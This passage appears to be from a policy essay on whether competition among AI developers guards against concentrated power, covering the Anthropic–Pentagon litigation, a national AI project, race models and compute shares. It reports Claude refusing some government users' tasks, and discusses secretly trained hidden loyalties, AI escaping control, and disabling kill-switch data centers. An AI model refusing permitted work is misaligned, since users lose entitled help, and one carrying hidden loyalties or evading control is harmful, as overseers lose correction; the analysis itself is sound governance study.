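The California case also covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Lin suspended all these measures on March 26 and ruled in August that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken them even without that speech, and Lin found that it had failed to do so.

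Lin's evidence came mostly from the officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

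In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it could. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

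Lin had given both incidents much less weight. The best-documented refusals involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas had replied to Anthropic's lawyer that the current model's abilities mattered little, since the military would need a completely different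 model within months.

Katsas had a point, because a developer that can't change its current model still trains the next one, and could secretly train a loyalty or a refusal into it. But that is true of every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. If that uncertainty is enough to justify excluding a company, a defense secretary can probably exclude any AI company he says he doesn't trust. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

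On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

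While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies and private customers may use Claude. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

### Did rivals help Anthropic resist?

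Anthropic's rivals made its refusal much less effective. If four developers each independently had a 50% chance of refusing a particular demand, the chance that all of them would refuse would be only about 6%, compared with 50% if there were just one developer.

Replacing Claude still took time. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report that in early March Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That probably explains the six-month phase-out. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so his refusal didn't cut off its access to AI. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude at once, the military might have lost a useful tool for weeks or months. Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't cooperate.

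Anthropic survived the dispute very well. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue. The refusal also attracted customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. However, over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin suspended the measures within four weeks, so Anthropic's later growth is weak evidence that a developer could survive them without a court's protection.

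It also helped that Anthropic had a very capable model, Mythos, that its rivals couldn't yet match. In April, less than two months after Trump said the government didn't need Anthropic, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, Hegseth could not have turned to OpenAI. He would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, do without the best AI, or try to compel the company. Anthropic's refusal would have been more powerful, but Hegseth would also have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. Amodei would also have come much closer to having the veto over military operations that Hegseth accused him of seeking. Competition prevented that, which benefits even people who agree with Amodei's two limits.

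A joint refusal by all four companies would have put more pressure on the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could have run an open-weight model instead. That might have been good enough for sorting surveillance data, though officers would probably have been more reluctant to trust an older model with weapons. Antitrust law could also have hindered a joint refusal, and many people would object to four companies agreeing on what an elected government's army may do.

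The government asked only for lawful uses, and it obeyed the California court while the case continued. A president planning to seize power might demand unlawful uses and ignore the courts. He would also need just one willing supplier, so an agreement among three of the four developers would not stop him. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to everyone. Similarly, Congress could get around this problem by requiring the same limits in every military AI contract.

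## Would a single national AI project end the check?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because its managers didn't work for the government. A government that owned Anthropic could have replaced them, and one that owned every American developer wouldn't have needed another supplier. Some people still favor a single national project, because they think a race between developers is more dangerous than a monopoly.

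### How a government can get involved

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government can own part of a company without controlling it, or control what a company releases without owning any of it. The table starts with five independent American developers and shows how many would be left under each arrangement.

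| Form of involvement | What the government gains | Independent decision-makers left |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Influence as a large customer | Five |
| Licensing | A veto over training or release | Five, but one agency can stop any of them |
| Small stakes without votes | A share of the profits | Five, with a shareholder in common |
| Golden shares | A veto over a list of decisions | Five, except on the listed decisions |
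| Voting shares and board seats | A say in everything the companies do | From five down to one as the government's votes grow |
| Joint consortium | One shared program to train the best models | One for those models, up to five for products built on them |
| Full nationalization | Ownership and management | One |

A veto is less dangerous than the power to give orders. A president who could veto releases might stop OpenAI from selling the opposition a model that defends its computers, but he couldn't make OpenAI train a model loyal to him. But licensing could create a monopoly if the government issued only one license.

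The Trump administration obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*, objects that the share gives the state control over many corporate decisions. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, describes golden shares as a proposed middle path for AI companies and argues that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". "Reliably" is too strong, because TSMC, which makes nearly all of the best AI chips, began in 1987 with Taiwan's government owning almost half of it.

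### What Washington has proposed

The best-known call for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. According to MeriTalk, the commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies.

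The commission recommended multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and didn't clearly propose a single developer. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the project would work through such contracts and that the executive branch would settle the details. Those details would determine how many independent developers remained. In the original Manhattan Project, companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants, but the army decided what they made.

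The US government already compares one of its AI programs, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, and that program is spread across hundreds of organizations. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the first 278 projects for the mission, which uses AI to speed up science. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to 虎嗅网's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026).

President Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies in an interview on September 28, 2026. When the interviewers asked about taking shares in them instead, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In TIME's (2026) transcript, he also said America was "winning against the world by a lot", so he may see little need for a national project.

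Government stakes in AI companies are a more realistic prospect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that in June Trump spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Sam Altman reportedly suggested in July that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a US sovereign fund. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants the government to have voting shares and seats on each company's board, which would let it block decisions it considered harmful, according to American Action Forum.

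Trump's government has often made this kind of deal. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts stakes in 40 companies, beginning in August 2025 with 9.9% of the chip maker Intel. She calls them bids for control with no exit strategy. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* identifies benefits for American manufacturing but warns that such stakes could politicize companies' decisions.

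A 5% government stake in OpenAI alone would be worth about $62 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported this autumn. It would give officials a financial reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic for a contract. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove that bias but give the government a reason to protect those companies from newcomers.

### The case for one project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examine whether merging Western AGI development would reduce racing, increase the West's lead over China and improve security.

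Western companies that no longer compete with one another have less reason to rush their safety tests. Pooling their chips could also put them further ahead of China. Suppose five American developers have 100,000 chips each and a Chinese project has 200,000. Each developer alone has half as many chips as the Chinese project, but together they have two and a half times as many. If pooling puts them a year ahead, they can spend nine months on safety and still finish first.

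However, China might respond to a single project by merging its own developers, stealing more research or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The project might also be slower because of bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas. If the government had created it to beat China, its leaders might find it politically hard to slow down, however far ahead they were.

The security argument for a single project is that it would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from the government. If five developers each have a 10% chance of losing their best model to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. A merged project would attract more determined thieves, but even if its risk was 20%, a theft would be less likely than with five developers. However, a successful theft would give the thieves the best model in the country, instead of perhaps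 the third best.

Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to do more to stop ordinary thieves than China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't help protect several projects, though they say they aren't security experts.

### How a race can make teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the argument against competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

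Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

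(*ε* ÷ *µ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε* ÷ *n*, which gives *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and it falls as *µ* grows, because differences in ability then matter more than the speed gained by cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second-best team divided by *e*, also capped at 1, so the leader takes more risks when its rival is close. The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

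| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 5 | Five teams, *µ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

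The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If competing developers watch one another, the knowledge that helps them detect a bid for control could also make them cut corners on safety.

In the model, a merger helps much less if it makes the remaining rivals more hostile. Suppose five American teams and one Chinese team know everyone's capability, *µ* is 1 and hostility, *e*, is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 72%. Merging the American teams leaves two teams and lowers the chance to 42%. But if the merger alarms China and *e* rises to 1, the chance is 67%, only five percentage points lower than before the merger.

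These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model is heavily simplified. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it gives every pair of teams the same level of enmity and doesn't let the race unfold over time. The model also has no regulator, and the first AI decides the outcome, so a developer that finishes second can't restrain the winner. In the model, a team with no rivals automatically takes full precautions, but a real monopoly could still be careless.

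The model's biggest omission on the question of unchecked power is how the winner uses the AI. It counts every safe AI as a success, so a winner who used a perfectly safe AI to become dictator would get the full score of 1.

### The case against one project

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is probably bad overall because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and it would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.

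A single national project would also be closer to the president. The government would work closely with any AGI developer, but a president has limited time and staff. He couldn't know the leaders of five developers equally well or choose all their managers, but he could appoint a friend to run a single project. The project would then have the state's soldiers, spies and money behind it, and the president would have the best AI.

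Hadshar and Davidson call the question "very unclear" and say that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. They say they could be wrong if several projects are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to slow a race between them, or if China is unable to speed up in response. They could also be wrong if someone designs a single project with safeguards that work, though they had not seen a convincing plan.

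Much of the disagreement depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a coup. If the chance of losing control is 10%, the merger removes only two points of risk, less than it adds, but if the chance is 40%, it removes eight. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who accepts all their other arguments but thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could reasonably want one project.

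Hadshar and Davidson don't think AI development will inevitably end up in one project, which is some people's reason for designing a good one early. Rising costs might leave fewer developers, but if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, there is room for at least two. Rules on outside access could stop a leader from getting too far ahead for others to catch up. A government that needs AI for defense can buy it from several companies, as it buys aircraft.

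There are also ways to slow a race without merging the developers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that developers could need a central body's approval to train any much more capable model. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further in its "Plan A", in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

Uncertainty about AI favors delaying a single national project, because a government can merge separate developers later but would struggle to split them up again. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy with similar reasoning from the research organization RAND, which wants the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. But if a government waits too long, one developer could already be far ahead.

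### A company that the whole world can buy

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative to nationalization. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would promise not to seize the companies, force out foreign shareholders or impose punitive taxes.

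In the one-company version, the United States would help a single "AGI Corp" get far ahead. The government could subsidize the company, limit other developers' access to chips and let it buy competitors. Foreign countries could own shares, perhaps up to 20% each. In the version with several companies, the government wouldn't favor any of them, so the market would look more like today's.

Bostrom sees advantages in having either one company without a close competitor or several competing companies, and doesn't choose between them. A single company could pause to fix a dangerous model, and if it refused to make a harmful product, nobody else would make it instead. Several companies would give customers better prices and make it harder for one owner to gain extreme power.

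Bostrom argues that either version would spread power more widely than nationalization. A project owned by the US government would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Even if every American had an equal share, its Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), would be about 0.96. He estimates that ownership of the world's stocks is only slightly more equal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and most of the world's poor own no stocks.

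His more important argument is that a private company and a government could block each other. A president would need the company's cooperation to use its AI for a coup, and the company would have to obey the law. Rich and powerful shareholders would also have a reason to oppose a seizure. The company could make a seizure harder by keeping some of its models and data centers in other countries.

The government and the company would not block each other if the president and the chief executive were allies. The two sides would probably have to work closely together, because Bostrom expects AI could advance too fast for ordinary regulation. He suggests regular meetings with senior officials, perhaps including the president, or government staff inside the company. In the one-company version, AGI Corp would also depend on the government to hold back its competitors, giving it a strong reason to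 keep the president happy.

Selling shares widely doesn't spread control unless the shares carry votes. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, but its founders still have a majority of the general vote. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but most founders would probably resist that.

### Could checks inside the project replace rivals?

A single project could have an independent board, outside auditors and a legal duty to sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson would also consider banning it from lobbying or buying media companies. But they ask what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it was hugely powerful.

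Less powerful organizations have already overcome checks of this kind. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't make the decision last. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, in one night. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

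Secrecy would make the problem worse. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Courts usually can't act unless someone brings a case, and a department of a national project generally couldn't sue the project's director. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers, and it knew what the government had demanded.

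Auditors would also have no rival frontier model to help them examine the project's own.

Internal checks would be more reliable if outsiders held something that the director couldn't take back. In one design from Hadshar and Davidson, the central project would only train and safety-test models. It would have to give several companies models nearly as good as its best, which they would adapt and sell access to. If those companies had their own copies and chips, they could keep running the models after a dispute with the director. But every copy could contain the same hidden loyalty, and the companies would need new copies from the project as its models improved.

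Bostrom also describes data centers that shut down unless enough outsiders regularly send a coded message. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centers need messages from at least four. Any six could stop the project by withholding their messages, but five could not. He proposes this to protect foreign investors, but judges, state governors and leaders of both parties in Congress could hold the keys instead.

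Such a system wouldn't depend on the director obeying an order. But the keyholders would have to discover the abuse in time, and the director might threaten them, disable the mechanism or secretly build a data center without it. The keyholders might also hesitate to use their keys if hospitals, banks and the army relied on the project's AI, because the whole country would lose its best AI at once, with no rival developer to take over.

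## How many developers, and how independent, would be enough?

A government that decides against a single national project still has to decide how many developers it wants and how independent they should be, and the answer depends on the threat. A sixth American developer would add very little protection against a president who can command every American company, but it could break up a cartel.

| Threat | What must remain for the check to hold | What one more developer adds |
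|---|---|---|
| One developer outgrows the rest | Rivals that together match the leader and can combine their strength in time | A little, if it brings chips that the other rivals didn't already have |
| The developers form a cartel | One capable developer that stays out and has room for the others' customers | A lot, because larger groups find it harder to collude |
| A supplier puts pressure on its customers | One capable developer that can run for months without that supplier | Nothing, if it uses the same supplier |
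| A government gives an order | One capable developer that can refuse, because courts protect it or because it is out of reach | Little, if the same government can command it |

How capable the remaining developer must be also depends on what the others do. If four developers all refuse to serve an opposition newspaper, a fifth can serve it with very few chips. But if the four raise their prices together, a fifth with a tenth of the industry's chips can take only a small part of their business, and the cartel may survive.

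### When one cause stops everyone

A chemical plant may have three pressure sensors so that it stays safe when one breaks. But if a technician sets all three wrongly, the extra sensors are useless. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the nuclear industry has studied it since the 1970s. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, separate the root cause from the coupling factor that spreads it. In this example, the root cause is the technician's mistake, and the coupling factor is that one person serviced every sensor.

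The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose each of *n* developers fails to resist a bid for control with probability *p*, and a shared cause disables all of them with probability *c*. The chance that nobody resists is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

If the shared cause occurs, all the developers fail together, however many there are. Otherwise, all *n* developers have to fail separately for the check to fail, which quickly becomes unlikely as *n* grows.

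| Number of developers | *p* = 30%, *c* = 10% | *p* = 30%, *c* = 5% | *p* = 75%, *c* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 33.5% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 13.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 7.6% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 5.2% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.1% |

With *p* at 30% and *c* at 10%, the second developer cuts the risk by 19 percentage points, the fourth by less than two and the fifth by half a point. No number of developers can bring it below the shared risk of 10%. If that shared risk were halved to 5%, three developers would be safer than a thousand are with *c* at 10%.

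Adding developers keeps reducing the risk for longer when each one is likely to give in. Only one of the Pentagon's four AI suppliers refused its terms in 2026. If that were typical, *p*, the chance that a developer gives in, would be 75%, and going from three developers to ten would cut the risk from 48% to 15%. But the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, and more companies would presumably refuse to help with an obvious coup.

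### What the formula leaves out

The values of *p* and *c* are invented, whereas safety engineers can consult records of past failures. Under one of their standard checklists, shared causes account for between 1% and 10% of a sensor's failures. In the example with *c* at 10%, the shared cause accounts for about 27% of each developer's failures (10 ÷ 37). That assumes AI developers are more closely tied together than sensors, which seems fair for companies that share a government and several cloud suppliers. The share could be higher still, because someone planning a takeover would look for whatever disables the most rivals at once, while a technician who miscalibrates sensors does so by accident.

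A shared cause may not stop every developer from resisting, however. The formula is a version of the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that this model always assumes a shared cause disables every component. A later alternative, the binomial failure rate model, gives each component some chance of surviving. Suppose the shared cause still strikes with probability 10%, but each developer has a 20% chance of resisting even then. The chance that nobody resists falls to 3.5% with five developers and 1.1% with ten, so adding developers still helps. A presidential order fits this model better than a power cut does, because a company that receives the order may go to court.

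Developers also influence one another. If two give in, a third may decide that resistance is hopeless, even though it is still able to resist. Engineers usually treat such cascades separately from common causes, and the formula does not include them.

Finally, the formula assumes that one refusal is enough. If a would-be ruler needs only one willing supplier, he is stopped only if every developer refuses, and the chance of that is (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* at 30% and *c* at 10%, that chance is 31% for three developers and 15% for five. In this case, adding developers makes the public less safe, unless a law forbids all of them to supply what he wants.

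### The others together must match the leader

A developer can refuse to cooperate and still be too weak to stop anyone. Computing power is a rough measure of a developer's strength. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work).

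| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10% |

If OpenAI's leaders had tried to take control, no single rival would have had as much computing power as OpenAI, but the other four together would have had two and a half times as much. Any two of them could also have matched OpenAI, except Meta and xAI together.

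If the leader has a share *s* of the computing power, and rivals holding a fraction *f* of the rest resist, they match the leader when:

*f* × (1 − *s*) ≥ *s*

When OpenAI had 28% of the total computing power, rivals with about 40% of the rest could have matched it if they had resisted together. Matching a leader with 40% of the total would take rivals with two-thirds of the rest. If the leader has more than 50%, all its rivals combined can't match it.

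Better methods can also give one developer an advantage over the rest. If OpenAI had found a way to get 2.5 times as much work out of each chip, it would have nearly equaled the other four combined without buying more chips. A leader that automates its research could make such a gain long before it owned most of the chips. The others would also have to share models, staff and plans to use their combined strength, which competing companies would struggle to arrange in a few weeks.

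A developer that rents chips from a competitor can lose them to that competitor. If Google took back 200,000 H100-equivalents that it rents to a rival, the difference between their computing capacities would shift by 400,000 in Google's favor, because the rival would lose 200,000 and Google would gain them.

The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google, where the plausible range is about one million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. They are also a year old. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, and SpaceX has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

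Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A government or a group of companies resisting a takeover could run a rival's model, or an open-weight one, on the rest. But only a few companies own most of that hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

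Matching the leader's computing power is only a rule of thumb. Defenders who start early may need less, and equal computing power may not help those who start late.

### What balance-of-power theory says

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers make the world most stable. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. They called a system stable if no nation came to dominate it, most of its members survived and no large war broke out, so their question overlaps with the question of how many AI developers would be enough.

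Deutsch and Singer's argument is partly arithmetic. Two powers form one pair and five form ten, and a power's enemy in one dispute may be its ally in another. Each of five powers also has four others to watch, so it can give each only about a quarter of its attention. They thought this divided attention would slow arms races, because a country needs to concentrate on an enemy to keep up with it.

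Kenneth Waltz thought two powers were safer than more. According to Wayman's *Bipolarity and War*, Waltz argued that the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other and were strong enough to restrain their own allies, as when Washington made Britain and France back down over the Suez Canal in 1956. He thought governments would misjudge one another more often if they had more powers to watch.

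Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that in a system of three powers, two could easily combine against the third, divide its possessions and leave only two. He considered four the smallest acceptable number above two. This is a mild concern for AI, which has three developers at the very front.

Wayman tested both sides' ideas against wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1965. Wars tended to be smaller when two countries held most of the strength. But in the twentieth century, there was more war when countries were divided into two hostile blocs. Both sides could therefore be partly right, because the number of strong countries and the number of blocs are different things. These are correlations from a fairly small number of wars, and the finding about blocs did not hold for the nineteenth century.

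AI developers share investors and suppliers rather than forming two separate camps. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google rents computers to several of its rivals. On Deutsch and Singer's reasoning, such ties should reduce hostility. Less hostility may be good for safety, since hostile developers have more reason to cut corners, but a company that has invested in rival developers also has more to lose by fighting one of them.

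The comparison with countries is flawed in several ways. Balance-of-power theory usually assumes that no authority stands above the great powers, but most AI developers answer to a government that could either stop a dangerous leading developer or command all of its rivals. A company's owners may also willingly sell it to the leader for a good price, whereas countries seldom agree to cease to exist. Waltz's superpowers could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, but a developer might be unable to retaliate if the leader had already hacked its computers.

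Deutsch and Singer expected even systems with many powers to destroy themselves in the long run, as the losers dropped out one by one. They pointed to Italy, where 70 or 80 city-states in 1300 had become ten by 1527. New AI developers slow that process, but only a few have enough money to reach the frontier.

None of this gives a number that a regulator could use. The theory is more useful as a warning that adding rivals changes how they behave toward one another, an effect that the common-cause formula omits.

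### Five tests of independence

Two developers that look separate may have the same weak point. Five tests cover the main possibilities:

- **Compute:** neither developer rents a large part of its computers from the other, and no single company provides a large part to both.
- **Owners:** neither owns part of the other, and no competitor or supplier owns part of both. (Index funds don't count, because they own part of nearly everything.)
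- **Jurisdiction:** no single government can give orders to both.
- **Leadership:** nobody controls, manages or sits on the board of both.
- **Model lineage:** neither trained its current models on the other's weights or on large numbers of its answers, and they didn't both train on the same third model. A hidden loyalty could otherwise spread from one to the other.

The table applies these tests to eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For each test, it gives the size of the largest group in which no two developers fail the test together, chosen first from all eight and then from the three leading ones.

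| Test | Out of eight | Out of the top three | Links that reduce the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 | 2 | Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX; Moonshot has ties to Alibaba's cloud |
| Owners | 5 | 2 | Google owns part of Anthropic and SpaceX; Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own part of Anthropic and OpenAI; Alibaba owns part of Moonshot |
| Jurisdiction | 2 | 1 | Five are American and three are Chinese |
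| Leadership | 7 | 3 | A Google executive was on SpaceX's board in May 2026 |
| Model lineage | about 5 | 3 | American agencies accuse all three Chinese developers of copying American models |
| All five tests | 2 at most | 1 | |

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so OpenAI and Google count as separate on the compute test. OpenAI is still vulnerable to those suppliers. Anthropic spreads its work across more clouds, but two Amazon sites probably supplied about half of its computing power at the end of 2025.

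If the compute test also covered chip factories, the American developers would all be linked by their reliance on TSMC, though a stoppage there would hurt them only gradually.

The Chinese links are less certain. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, and some of that investment was reportedly credit for Alibaba's cloud. The stake has probably shrunk as others invested. When the American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying, they didn't specify how much of each Chinese model came from which American one, so the lineage count could be off by one or two.

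Requiring all five tests leaves at most one American and one Chinese developer. That is too pessimistic for most purposes, because each threat involves only some of the tests. For example, if a cloud company turns hostile, six of the eight developers could be on separate computers, and it doesn't matter that five of the eight are under the same president. Jurisdiction matters when the danger comes from a government, and lineage matters when it comes from a loyalty hidden in a model.

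The tests are also matters of degree. OpenAI and Google are both under American law, but each can sue the government separately, and Anthropic won one of its two cases against the government. As long as courts work and officials obey them, the five American developers are more independent than they appear in the table. If a president ignored the courts, the table would be about right.

The strongest developers also aren't always the most independent. Anthropic has the most business customers but rents its computers, while Alibaba and DeepSeek are outside an American president's direct authority but months behind the leading developers.

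### What it would cost to do better

A government can try to increase the number of developers, make each one more likely to resist, or reduce what they have in common. The table compares several measures, using the symbols from the common-cause formula.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block mergers between developers | Keeps *n* from falling | A failing developer may close instead of finding a buyer |
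| Fund another American developer | Raises *n* by one | Billions of dollars a year |
| Make a runaway leader sell its weights | Brings more rivals close to the leader | Less reward for being first, and more copies of the same faults |
| Protect employees who refuse or report illegal orders | Lowers *p* | Some false alarms and leaked secrets |
| Keep a reserve of chips outside the big clouds | Lowers *c* when the threat is a supplier | Paying for chips that may sit idle |
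| Require long notice before a cloud cuts off a developer | Lowers *c* when the threat is a supplier | Slower action against a dangerous customer |
| Require a court's approval before one order binds several developers | Lowers *c* when the threat is a government | Slower action in a real emergency |
| Support a developer in a third jurisdiction | Adds a rival outside American and Chinese control | Billions of dollars a year, and it would still need chips |

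Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At $2 an hour, a developer as large as xAI was at the end of 2025 would need nearly $11 billion a year for computing power alone. That is more than three times the $3.3 billion that, according to Segal, the US government invested in nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. If *p* is 30% and *c* is 10%, the chance that nobody resists would fall by less than two percentage points with four developers instead of three.

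A reserve would be much cheaper. At the same price, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.8 billion a year. OpenAI was using only about that many at the end of 2023, when it had a very large number of users. The reserve couldn't train a model to match today's leaders, but it could keep an existing model running for courts, hospitals and newspapers if a cloud company cut off the model's developer. If the reserve is meant to protect against a president as well as cloud companies, the government shouldn't run it.

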